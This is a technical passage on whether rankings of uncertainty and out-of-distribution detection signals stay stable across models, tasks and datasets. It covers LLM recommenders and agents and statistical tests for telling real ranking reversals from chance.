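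Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, tested directly whether a ranking of error-detection signals persists. A model ranked 20 news articles, books, films or businesses for a user, and made an error if its top ten omitted the item the user had chosen. They compared how well eight signals detected these errors in 4,000 cases. Each model's recommendations stayed fixed, so no signal could score higher by improving them.

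The table gives the AUROC of four of the signals. Top-10 mass is computed by prompting the model to pick a single item and adding up the probabilities of the ten items it had ranked highest. The second signal is the entropy of the probabilities averaged over five shuffles of the candidates.

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama, shorter user history | Llama, less item text | Llama, unpopular items | Qwen3-8B |
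|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10 mass | 0.628 | 0.634 | 0.640 | 0.547 | 0.447 |
| Entropy over shuffled lists | 0.546 | 0.561 | 0.551 | 0.511 | 0.559 |
| Top probability after temperature scaling | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.538 |
| Agreement of five sampled rankings | 0.533 | 0.536 | 0.523 | 0.506 | 0.381 |

Changing the input to Llama barely affected the lead of top-10 mass. The lead shrank when the chosen item was unpopular, and with these 1,312 cases the confidence intervals of the top signals overlap. Changing the model had a larger effect. On Qwen, top-10 mass fell below chance, and picking it because of the Llama result would give a regret of 0.11. Kendall's tau for all eight signals is 0.36, since 19 of the 28 pairs kept their order.

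Withholding the 20% of Llama's recommendations with the lowest top-10 mass reduced the error rate from 39.3% to 35.5%. The same rule raised Qwen's error rate from roughly 37% to 40.9%. With the best signals for Qwen, the error rate was 35.7%.

Dividing the logits by a single constant could also change which signal ranked first. Qwen's probabilities were extremely concentrated, and dividing its logits by about 8.6 raised the AUROC of plain entropy from 0.442 to 0.599, above all eight signals in the main comparison. The same step made no difference to entropy with Llama. The two models may not represent good recommenders, though. Almost half of Llama's rankings repeated the candidates in the order given or in reverse.

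### How correctness labels and answer length can favour a signal

A ranking can also change because of the way a benchmark decides which answers are right. Random mistakes are fairly harmless. If half the answers are right and the judge mislabels a random share η of them, then in a large sample

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2η) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

If the judge makes random mistakes 10% of the time, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Both signals look worse, but their order stays the same. The order can change when the judge's mistakes are related to one of the signals.

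Answer length is a likely source of such a relation. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.86 and a 20-token answer has 0.36, so longer answers look less certain. A judge that counts shared words can also penalise length. With "Paris" as the reference, the answer "Paris" gets an F1 score of 1, while "The capital of France is the city of Paris" gets 0.2 because only one of its nine words matches.

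The invented example below combines the two effects. Signal A mostly follows answer length, signal B perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and the word-counting judge rejects every long answer.

| Answer | Length | Truth | Judge's label | Rank by A | Rank by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | right | right | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | short | right | right | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | short | wrong | wrong | 2 | 6 |
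| 4 | long | right | wrong | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | long | right | wrong | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | long | wrong | wrong | 5 | 5 |

Signal A has an AUROC of 0.5 against the truth, which is no better than chance, and signal B has an AUROC of 1. The benchmark would still rank A higher, because A has an AUROC of 0.88 against the judge's labels and B has 0.63.

Using a language model as the judge avoids the problem with word counts, but it can favour self-assessment methods such as P(True). If the judge and the tested model make the same error, both rate the wrong answer as correct, and P(True) is scored as right when it has missed a mistake. Unit tests and exact numerical answers avoid both problems, so grading by a judge is unlikely to explain the reversals on GSM8K and HumanEval.

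### Agents

An agent's output is a sequence of messages and actions, such as looking up a booking, asking the customer a question and changing the booking. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether signals for single answers still work for such sequences. They ran five models on four sets of tasks that require tools. One set came from BFCL-v4, a benchmark of function calls, and the other three simulated customer service for an airline, a telecom company and a shop. They used the signals to predict whether the agent had completed the task.

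A token-based signal gives one number per turn, so somebody has to choose how to turn these into a single score, such as by taking the first, the last, the lowest or the mean. To measure agreement between runs, Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times. The simplest useful comparison was the overlap between the sets of actions the agent had used. Another used a separate model to judge whether two runs had reached the same outcome.

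The next table shows how four signals did with one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Signal (AUROC) | BFCL-v4 | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, first turn | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Sequence probability, mean of turns | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Overlap of actions | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

On the telecom tasks, sequence probability scores 0.23 when taken from the first turn and 0.73 when averaged over the turns. The intervals, about ±0.10 and ±0.15, do not overlap. A benchmark that lists only "sequence probability", without the turns used, could therefore put the method near the top or far below chance.

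Length probably explains part of the better result. Averaging the length-normalised version over the same turns gives an AUROC of only 0.34, which means that per-token probabilities tended to be higher in failed runs than in successful ones. The plain product may have worked because failed runs contained longer messages or actions. A team that used it would then be relying on a pattern that a change of prompt could easily remove.

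No way of combining the turns was reliable across tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 0.72 on the retail tasks but 0.24 on the telecom tasks. Of the 240 results for token-based signals in the main comparison, 91 were below 0.5. Of those, 21 had intervals entirely below 0.5, mostly on the telecom tasks.

Agreement led most often, though by less than the individual high scores suggest. Bouchard and Chauhan took each family's best signal for every combination of model and task set, then averaged the results. The mean AUROC was 0.71 for agreement between actions, 0.69 for both self-assessment and the model that compares outcomes, 0.63 for token probabilities and 0.60 for agreement between final messages. These averages favour families with more variants, since each variant is another chance to score well. Self-assessment had two variants and the comparison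 of outcomes only one, so they may be closer to the leader than the averages suggest. Token probabilities did poorly despite having many variants.

The best-performing family of methods also depended on the tasks. P(True) scored at least 0.75 with all five models on BFCL-v4, but it scored above 0.6 with only one of them on the airline tasks. On those tasks, agreement methods outscored self-assessment methods with every model.

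Agreement between runs is an unreliable sign of success when an agent fails repeatedly. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs. The signal that compares outcomes fell to 0.34, while P(True) reached 0.85.

Most of these detailed rankings are uncertain. The airline set has only 50 tasks, and eight of the 20 combinations had fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. The typical interval was ±0.17 in those eight and ±0.10 in the rest. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore call the rankings within each combination descriptive. When they compared agreement and self-assessment on the same airline tasks, the gap was clearly above zero for only one model, Qwen3.5-9B.

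The labels are mostly objective, because the benchmarks check the final state of a database or the actions taken. In 40 of the 114 retail tasks, however, GPT-4.1 also judges whether the agent met certain requirements. GPT-4.1 belongs to the same model family as GPT-4o-mini, one of the agents. Bouchard and Chauhan advise taking this into account when reading the self-assessment results on retail, but they did not measure how much it affects the ranking.

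### When entropy changes sign

A signal can also predict something other than correctness. Some agents use the entropy of their token probabilities to decide when to use more computation, for example by trying out several actions before choosing one. This assumes that extra computation helps most when entropy is high. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* that this holds in some settings and that the reverse is true in others.

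They let the agent continue from the same state with and without extra computation and recorded the difference in outcome. The table shows the rank correlation between entropy and this benefit. A positive value means that extra computation tends to help more in high-entropy states, and an asterisk marks values that differ significantly from zero.

| Environment | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
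|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | −0.327* | +0.184* | −0.346* |
| FEVER (checking claims) | −0.119* | −0.156* | +0.428* |
| APPS (programming) | +0.317* | −0.024 | −0.249* |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +0.133* | +0.335* | +0.287* |

The sign of the correlation changes between models in three of the four environments, with WebShop the exception, and it changes between environments for every model. In two further environments, most of the correlations are close to zero.

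Li and colleagues tested whether differences in the scale of entropy could explain the reversals. They converted entropy to quantiles for each model and environment, and also tried several transformations that preserve its order. Rank correlations necessarily kept their signs, because they depend only on order. Ordinary correlations also kept theirs where the relationship was strong.

Their explanation is that high entropy has two causes. An agent may have several reasonable options, and then trying them out helps. Or it may lack the information it needs, and then extra attempts build on the same gap and can make things worse. If entropy raises the benefit with slope β in the first kind of state and lowers it with slope α in the second, the overall correlation is roughly

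ρ ≈ β − (α + β) · s

where s is the share of states that lack information. The sign changes when s passes β / (α + β). A model with more relevant knowledge has a smaller s, so two models can have opposite signs on the same task.

An experiment on HotpotQA only partly supports this explanation. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the correct evidence in advance, the correlation rose from −0.04 to +0.31, as the formula predicts. When they restricted the available evidence, the correlation rose to +0.12, although the formula predicts a fall. The starting value of −0.04 is also far from the −0.33 in the main comparison for the same model and environment. The estimate therefore seems to vary a lot with test conditions, and the proposed cause is less certain than the reversals.

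Using a signal with the wrong sign can be worse than using no signal. Li and colleagues trained a rule that uses entropy and other features, such as the number of steps so far, to decide when to use extra computation. On FEVER, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 49.8% of tasks with this rule and on 37.0% without any extra computation. When they reversed the sign of every weight in the rule, the model's success rate fell to 13.0%.

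## How can a real reversal be told from chance?

A reversal is probably real if each method leads in one of the two settings by more than chance would usually produce. The size of the lead that chance could produce depends on whether a team expects the test images, the training run or the whole dataset to change after the benchmark.

### How often chance alone changes the order

Suppose method A is truly better than method B by the same amount in two settings, and a researcher measures the gap once in each. If the true gap equals the standard error of the measurement (the typical size of its random error), the two results will show opposite orders 27% of the time. If the true gap is twice the standard error, this happens about 4% of the time. Two equally good methods will change order half the time.

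In forecasting, any lead over the baseline must sometimes be luck. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes one such case, the random walk, which is a series that changes by purely random steps. The best possible forecast is the last observed value, so a method that beats it has been lucky, and a large enough test should reveal this. Nobody knows the true order of uncertainty signals in advance, so researchers have to estimate the effect of chance by repeating the experiment.

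Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for a common OOD experiment, the open-set simulation. Researchers randomly split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, train a classifier on the known classes, and test how well a method detects the unknown ones. They usually average over three to five splits, although there are about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 600 known classes from ImageNet's 1,000.

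Kirchheim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per dataset with five methods: MSP, temperature scaling, ODIN, dropout sampling and OpenMax, which adds an "other" class to the classifier's output. They drew five results for each method, averaged them, noted the winner and repeated this 10,000 times. If five simulations were enough to identify the best method, the same one would win almost every time. ODIN usually won most often, but temperature scaling and OpenMax also had a substantial chance of winning on every dataset. On TinyImageNet, with one precision-based metric, every method had a more than 15% chance of winning, including the MSP baseline.

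Results varied with the random seed as well as the split. On handwritten digits, the AUROC of MSP varied considerably over 100 seeds with the same split.

Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many simulations they needed before a t-test found a significant difference in AUROC between two methods. Five or fewer were enough for only six pairs, and for several pairs even 1,000 were not enough. The methods in some of those pairs may be equally good.

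They used Welch's t-test, which treats the two methods' scores as separate samples and so makes small gaps harder to detect than they need to be. Suppose each method's AUROC varies with a standard deviation of 4 points between simulations, and one method is truly better by 1 point. If researchers test the methods on separate splits, the gap between their averages over five simulations has a standard error of 4 · √(2/5) = 2.5 points, and the better method has the higher average only 65% of the time. If they test both on the same splits and networks, a hard split lowers both scores, so the scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.8 points and the better method has the higher average 89% of the time.

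The number of test images also affects how much a detector's score varies by chance. If a detector's true FPR95 is p and the benchmark has n unfamiliar images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 655 images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, this is at most 1.95 percentage points. To check whether a sample of that size preserves a ranking, Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of 14 larger OOD sets and ranked 21 detectors on every sample. For each combination of classifier and dataset, the mean rank correlation with the ranking on the full set was between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 means an identical order.

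However, a correlation over 21 detectors mostly reflects the large gaps between good and bad ones. So 655 images are enough to reject a bad detector, but may not be enough to tell the best detector from the second best when leads are as small as those on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

FPR95 typically varied by 1.4 to 1.8 points between samples of the same dataset and by 12.7 to 16.4 points between datasets. However, the variation between datasets reflects how hard they are, and a harder dataset does not necessarily change the ranking of the detectors.

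### From ranks to groups of tied methods

When researchers compare many methods in many settings, they often convert the scores to ranks, because a two-point gap may be large on one dataset and small on another. Each setting in which they tested every method is called a block. Within each block, the best method gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Tied methods each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy.

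Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, give a worked example. They ranked six signals by how well they catch the errors of CIFAR-10 classifiers on ordinary test images, as measured by AUGRC. They trained five networks with each of three training methods, which makes 15 blocks. Three of the signals, MSP, energy and fDBD, are familiar from earlier comparisons. The other three are GEN, a variant of the entropy of the softmax output; CTM, which measures the angle between an input's features and the weights of the nearest class; and "Confidence", a score that the network learns during training.

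The first step is the Friedman test, which checks whether the mean ranks differ more than they would if all the methods were equally good. With k methods, N blocks and a mean rank of R̄ⱼ for method j, the test statistic is

Q = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · Σⱼ (R̄ⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

If the six signals were equally good, every mean rank would be close to 3.5 and the Friedman test's Q would be around 5. Q is 46.16, and chance would produce a value this large less than once in 100 million experiments. The signals therefore differ, but the test does not show which ones.

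For that, researchers often use the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

CD = q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where q depends on the number of methods and is 2.85 for six methods at the usual 5% level. With 15 blocks, the critical difference is 1.95 ranks. With 35 blocks, it would be 1.27.

Conover's test, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use, is less strict because it takes into account how well the blocks agree. Its standard error for the gap between two mean ranks is

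SE = √(k(k + 1)(1 − W) / (6(N − 1))), with W = Q / (N(k − 1))

W is 1 if every block has the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. In the example W is 0.62, so the standard error is 0.44 ranks and two signals differ significantly if they are at least about 0.88 ranks apart. The appendix gives a larger standard error, 0.68, which would leave energy tied with fDBD. The usual formula, given here, reproduces the groups that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report.

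Six signals make 15 pairs, so some pairs may look different by chance even if each test has only a 5% risk of error. Holm's correction limits the risk of finding any false differences to 5%. Researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14 and so on, and stop at the first one that exceeds its threshold. That pair and all the remaining ones count as tied.

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes how to turn such pairwise tests into a confidence interval for each method's rank. A method's best plausible rank is 1 plus the number of other methods that are significantly better. Its worst is the total number of methods minus the number that are significantly worse. The table applies this rule to the six signals.

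| Signal | Mean rank | Interval, Nemenyi | Interval, Conover | Interval, Conover with Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 1.67 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Confidence | 2.20 | 1–4 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| MSP | 3.07 | 1–5 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| CTM | 3.93 | 2–6 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| fDBD | 4.60 | 3–6 | 4–5 | 4–6 |
| Energy | 5.53 | 4–6 | 6 | 5–6 |

MSP could rank anywhere from first to fifth under the Nemenyi test, but it cannot rank first under Conover's test. If MSP came first in another study, a team using Conover's test could call that a reversal while a team using the Nemenyi test could call it chance, even though both started from the same 15 blocks.

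Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise such results as groups in which no pair differs significantly. These groups can overlap. GEN does not differ significantly from Confidence, nor Confidence from MSP, but GEN is significantly better than MSP. Methods in the same group are therefore not necessarily equally good. Confidence and MSP differ by 0.87 ranks, just below the 0.88 needed for significance, so a swap of ranks in a single block could have made the difference significant.

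In their main study of 22 signals, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report only the top group for each setting and do not correct for the number of pairs compared. As a check, they applied Holm's correction, which increased the average size of the top group from 2.8 to 5.0 signals without removing any of the original members. A signal's inclusion in a reported top group is therefore more reliable than another signal's exclusion from it.

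The 15 blocks in the worked example are also all training runs on a single dataset, CIFAR-10. The tiny p-value means the three methods would probably rank similarly if someone trained the classifiers again. It is not evidence about how the methods would rank on tissue slides, or even on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, because neither appears in any block.

### Two clear leads in opposite directions

Evidence for a reversal must include a clear lead for each method. For example, *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2018) compared six anomaly detectors, which learn from normal data and flag whatever looks different, on 35 non-image datasets. The detectors included kNN, the nearest-neighbour method, and fmGAN, a neural network that learns to imitate the normal data.

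Each detector has settings, such as the number of neighbours or layers. Škvára and colleagues chose these settings in four ways and ranked the detectors each time.

| How the settings were chosen | Mean rank of kNN | Mean rank of fmGAN | Leader | Lead in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AUROC on the test data | 3.94 | 1.99 | fmGAN | 1.95 |
| Best AUROC on labelled training data | 3.13 | 2.33 | fmGAN | 0.80 |
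| Labels for the 5% most suspicious training samples | 2.57 | 3.49 | kNN | 0.92 |
| Labels for the 1% most suspicious training samples | 2.14 | 4.30 | kNN | 2.16 |

The critical difference is 1.27 ranks, so fmGAN clearly leads in the first row and kNN clearly leads in the last. Chance could explain the lead in the two middle rows. The reversal likely occurred because Škvára and colleagues tried up to 450 combinations of settings for fmGAN and at most five for kNN, so good labels could help fmGAN far more. A ranking of detectors that were all tuned on labelled anomalies may therefore be wrong for a team that has almost none.

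Other results can look like a reversal without being one. Suppose method A leads method B by 3.0 points on a benchmark and trails it by 0.5 points in use, with a standard error of 1.0 for each gap. The gap has changed by 3.5 points, which is 2.5 times the standard error of that change (√2, or about 1.4). A has therefore very probably lost at least part of its lead. But its 0.5-point deficit could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that B is now better. Most of the apparent reversals in the calibration study by Yang and colleagues likewise lacked two clear gaps in opposite directions.

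Requiring a clear lead in both settings also means that researchers will miss many real reversals. If each true gap is twice its standard error, a test at the 5% level will detect each one 52% of the time, and both only 27% of the time. A ranking may therefore be unstable even when a study finds no significant reversal.

### Why the choice of rivals matters

The Nemenyi and Conover tests compare methods by mean rank. As Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) point out in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, a method's mean rank depends on every other method in the comparison. Adding or removing a third method can therefore change whether the tests find a significant difference between the first two.

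Benavoli and colleagues give an example in which algorithms A and B are tested on 20 datasets. B scores 80 and A scores 50 on the first ten, and the scores are reversed on the other ten, so the two should tie. They then add three algorithms that all score between A and B on the first ten datasets. On the other ten, two of the three beat both A and B, and one loses to both. The mean ranks are now 2.5 for B and 4.0 for A. This gap of 1.5 exceeds the significance threshold of 1.4, so B is now rated significantly better than A, although neither algorithm's scores have changed.

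Including several versions of the researchers' own method can also distort mean ranks. Suppose a benchmark compares a new signal, three weaker variants of it, and an older signal. On half the datasets, the new signal ranks first and its variants also outrank the older signal, which comes fifth. On the other half, the older signal ranks first and the new one second. The new signal's mean rank is 1.5 and the older one's is 3.0, although each outranks the other equally often. OOD benchmarks often include several members of one family, such as Mahalanobis and its variants, so their mean ranks may have this distortion.

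Including other methods in a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation with 20 datasets, Benavoli and colleagues made algorithm B better than algorithm A by 1.5 standard deviations and added three algorithms that were much better than both. A direct comparison of A and B detected the difference 94% of the time, but the test based on mean ranks detected it less than 5% of the time.

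The problem also appeared with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets, adding each of the ten possible pairs from five other classifiers in turn. The difference between the original two was significant with seven of the added pairs but not with the other three.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two methods in question, with a correction for the number of pairs. The simplest is the sign test, which counts how often each method wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the gaps. Suppose A's lead over B on eight datasets, in points, is

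3.0, 2.5, 1.8, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, −0.4, −0.2

The Wilcoxon test ranks the gaps by size, ignoring their signs, so 0.2 gets rank 1 and 3.0 gets rank 8. It then adds up the ranks separately for each sign. B's two wins have ranks 1 and 2, a total of 3, while A's wins total 33. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time, so A's lead is significant. The sign test counts only wins, and a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur by chance 29% of the time. The Wilcoxon test detects more differences but assumes that the gaps are spread symmetrically around their centre. On the 54 datasets, it gave a p-value of 0.0002 for the two naive Bayes classifiers, regardless of which other classifiers were in the comparison.

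Both tests need more datasets than many benchmarks have. Even if A wins on all N datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ᴺ, which is 0.125 for four datasets and 0.0625 for five. So a researcher who treats the four ID datasets of *OpenOOD v1.5* as the sample cannot get a significant result from either test, however large the gaps are. Comparing a single pair of methods at the 0.05 level takes at least six datasets. Comparing all 15 pairs of six methods with Holm's correction takes at least ten, because the smallest p-value must be below 0.0033 for any difference to be significant. To show a reversal, a study needs this many datasets in each setting.

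Mean ranks are still a fair summary of how a method places among its rivals, as long as readers know who the rivals were. The objection is to using them to test whether one method beats another. It also applies to the reversal between kNN and fmGAN, because their published mean ranks depend on four other detectors. The leads are large, but only a direct comparison of the two on the 35 datasets could confirm that the other detectors did not inflate them.

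### What counts as the sample

The same scores can lead to different conclusions depending on what the researcher treats as a single observation. Neuhof and Benjamini showed this by ranking 15 language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They took 100 questions per subject and asked each in 100 wordings, which gave 570,000 answers per model. They ranked the models by accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to ranking signals.

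When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every answer as a separate observation, the intervals did not overlap and the ranking looked certain. When they averaged the answers within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. With the 100 wordings as the sample, the ranking again looked almost certain, even when they used only 57 wordings to match the number of subjects. The average gap between two models was the same in all three analyses, but its standard error changed because the models' relative strength varied much more between subjects than between wordings.

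A ranking can therefore be certain across wordings but uncertain across subjects. A team that will ask about new subjects needs the wider intervals. The hospital has a similar choice between slides, patients and clinics. A test on thousands of slides from one clinic could rank the signals very precisely and still provide little evidence about their order at the next clinic.

Benchmark results are often not independent, so counting them as if they were can overstate the evidence. In the 2021 comparison by Tajwar and colleagues, Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 of 16 pairs of datasets. A sign test would give a p-value of 0.004 if the pairs were independent, but they come from only three ID datasets. If the winner depended mainly on the ID dataset, there would be effectively three independent observations, and even three wins out of three would give a p-value of 0.25. The appropriate p-value is probably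 between these two.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's main analysis has a related problem because it uses separate blocks for each metric. AURC and AUGRC therefore count separately, even though both are computed from the same outputs. If the two metrics always ranked the methods identically, counting both would double the number of blocks without adding information, and the Nemenyi critical difference would shrink by 29%.

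Even independent datasets would not be a random sample of the places where teams use these methods. Researchers tend to use datasets that are public, labelled and familiar. A p-value computed from them applies, at best, to other datasets of the same sort, and no correction can extend it to a hospital's archive. The comparison can still be useful as a description. If a method led on 30 very different datasets and never fell far behind, that is some reason to expect it to do well elsewhere, although nobody can attach a reliable probability to this. Showing a reversal takes less evidence, because two settings with clear and opposite leads refute the claim that the order never changes, even if nobody sampled them at random.

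### Keeping the size of the gaps

Ranks also discard how much better one method is than another. In one block of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's worked example, the AUGRC scores included 4.45 for Confidence, 4.62 for GEN, 4.74 for MSP and 5.48 for CTM. The step from MSP to CTM is more than four times as large as the step from Confidence to GEN, but each counts as one rank. With enough blocks, even a trivial difference will be significant in a rank test if it is consistent.

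When raw scores are averaged, a single dataset with very large gaps between methods can decide the result, so reporting both mean scores and ranks is useful. A conflict between the two can also reveal a mistake. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) describes such a case in a ranking of methods that predict software defects. Someone noticed that one method had a higher mean AUROC than another but a worse rank score, although it was ahead on all three products in the dataset. The cause was a bug in the study's implementation of the Nemenyi test.

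Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin below which a difference between two methods does not matter, such as 2 percentage points of accuracy, and testing whether the difference exceeds it. A reversal then counts only if each method leads by more than the margin in the setting where it ranks higher. This excludes reversals between nearly tied methods. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, or use separate data to choose it.

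To compare two signals on one dataset, a team can use a paired bootstrap. The team draws a sample of the same size from its labelled cases, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. It computes both signals' scores on this sample and records the gap between them. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the lead is unlikely to come from the choice of test cases.

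The pairing matters because two signals for the same model often miss the same errors. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled slides, and each signal releases 800. Signal A releases 40 errors and signal B releases 52. If the counts came from separate sets of slides, the gap of 12 would have a standard error of about 10 and could easily be chance. But if both signals release the same 35 errors, A alone releases 5 and B alone releases 17. The standard error is then about √(5 + 17) = 4.7, so the gap is about 2.6 standard errors. If many slides come from the same patient, the team should resample patients instead of slides, because a patient's slides tend to resemble each other.

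The bootstrap can also produce an interval for regret, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do with 2,000 resamples.

Benavoli and colleagues consider Bayesian methods better still. A hierarchical Bayesian model can separate the random error on each dataset from the real variation between datasets. Let δᵢ be the true gap between two methods on dataset i, and dᵢ the gap that researchers measure, with standard error sᵢ. A simple version of the model assumes

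dᵢ ~ Normal(δᵢ, sᵢ²) and δᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

μ is the average true gap, and τ is how much true gaps vary between datasets. If τ is zero, every reversal in the data comes from measurement error. If τ is large, some reversals are real, and the usual winner is truly worse on a share Φ(−μ/τ) of new datasets, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose method A leads method B by 2 points on average over 35 datasets, and the true gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the measurement error is small, the average lead has a standard error of about 0.5, so it is highly significant. Yet B is truly better on one new dataset in four (Φ(−2/3) = 0.25). A significant average lead can therefore coexist with frequent real reversals, which a team that sees only the p-value would miss.

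The model is again limited mainly by the number of datasets. With only four, the estimate of τ is very uncertain even when the measurements are precise. If the estimate is 3 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 11 points.

A team can also use leave-one-dataset-out regret to measure how well past results would have guided its choice. It sets one dataset aside, picks the method with the best average on the others, and records how far that method falls short of the best candidate on the dataset it set aside. It repeats this for every dataset. The next table shows the regret in points of AUROC, with KNN, ASH and Relative Mahalanobis as the candidates, based on far-OOD results from *OpenOOD v1.5*.

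| Dataset set aside | Best average on the others | Regret | Regret of always using KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ASH | 14.5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | KNN | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | KNN | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-1K | KNN | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Mean | | 5.3 | 1.7 |

KNN has the best average over all four datasets. Its mean regret of 1.7 points is too low an estimate for new data, because KNN was chosen using the results from all four. A team choosing without the CIFAR-10 results would have picked ASH, which has a regret of 14.5 points there. The mean regret of 5.3 points is a better estimate of how the selection rule would do on new data, although with only four datasets it depends heavily on the CIFAR-10 result.

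A method's largest regret is worth reporting alongside its mean. Across the four datasets, the largest regret is 5.5 points for KNN, 9.3 for Relative Mahalanobis and 14.5 for ASH. A team that must avoid a severe failure may prefer KNN for this reason alone. However, adding datasets can raise a method's largest regret but never lower it, so worst cases are comparable only if they cover the same datasets. The largest of many noisy values is also likely to be partly due to bad luck, so a second test on that dataset would often produce a smaller regret.

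## Why do rankings reverse?

Rankings reverse mainly because each signal measures only some of the ways an unfamiliar input can differ from familiar ones, and which differences matter depends on the data and the model. Researchers can often explain a particular reversal this way, but predicting the ranking for a new model has been much harder.

### Two toy datasets

Tajwar and colleagues built two small two-dimensional datasets on which the same two signals rank in opposite orders. The signals are the MSP of a linear classifier and the distance to the nearest training example. In both datasets, the familiar points form two classes that the classifier separates without error.

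In the first set, the two classes are tight clusters centred on (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the unfamiliar points are centred on (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's boundary runs roughly midway between the classes, near (−6, −6), and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary. The familiar clusters are centred about 5.7 units from the boundary, and the unfamiliar cluster about 17.7 units. MSP is therefore higher for every unfamiliar point than for any familiar one, so its AUROC is 0%. The distance signal has an AUROC of 100% because the unfamiliar points are about 12 units from the nearest class.

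In the second set, most familiar points lie on two circles of radius 2.5, one for each class, centred on (−5, −5) and (8, 8). The first class also has six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The unfamiliar points surround (0, 0) and are closer to the boundary than any familiar point, so MSP scores 100%. But they are only about one unit from the strays. Neighbouring points on the circles are 1.0 or 1.7 units apart, and only half of the familiar points are in the training set, so many familiar test points are further from their nearest training example than the unfamiliar points are. As a result, the distance signal scores 32.5%.

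Combining the distances differently changes this result again. On the second set, a signal that averages the distances to each class's examples and then takes the nearest class scores 100%, while one that averages over both classes scores 0%, because the unfamiliar points lie between the classes. On real images, too, the order of these two rules depends on the test set. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 as the training data, the first rule had an AUROC of 76.2% on house numbers and the second 44.1%, but on a collection of scenes the first had 77.4% and the second 82.7%.

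The toy sets are deliberately extreme. They prove that rankings can reverse without noise, faulty labels or any difference in accuracy, but not that real rankings reverse for the same reasons as in the toy sets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found similar situations in real images. ImageNet classifiers were about as certain on pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs, so detectors based on logits did little better than guessing. The classifiers were also less certain about familiar photographs that show several objects, because more than one label fits. When they used only such photographs as the familiar images, logit-based detectors had an AUROC of about 0.6 against ImageNet-OOD. A dataset with many such photographs would put MSP at a disadvantage.

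A distance measure can work well for one kind of OOD image and poorly for another, because the directions in feature space that best separate OOD images from in-distribution ones can differ. Li and colleagues restricted Mahalanobis to the directions that worked best for a given OOD set, a choice that requires having the OOD images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four networks. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

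### Level and sharpness

The reversals among vision-language models have a more exact explanation. The logits of these models are the similarities between an image and each class name. De la Jara and colleagues distinguish two properties of the logits fₖ(x):

level = maxₖ fₖ(x)

sharpness = maxₖ fₖ(x) − meanₖ fₖ(x)

Level is the strength of the best match, and sharpness is how far that match stands out from the others. MCM, the variant of MSP for these models, contains no information about the level, because a constant γ added to every logit cancels out of the softmax:

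exp(fₖ + γ) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ + γ) = (e^γ · exp fₖ) / (e^γ · Σᵢ exp fᵢ) = exp fₖ / Σᵢ exp fᵢ

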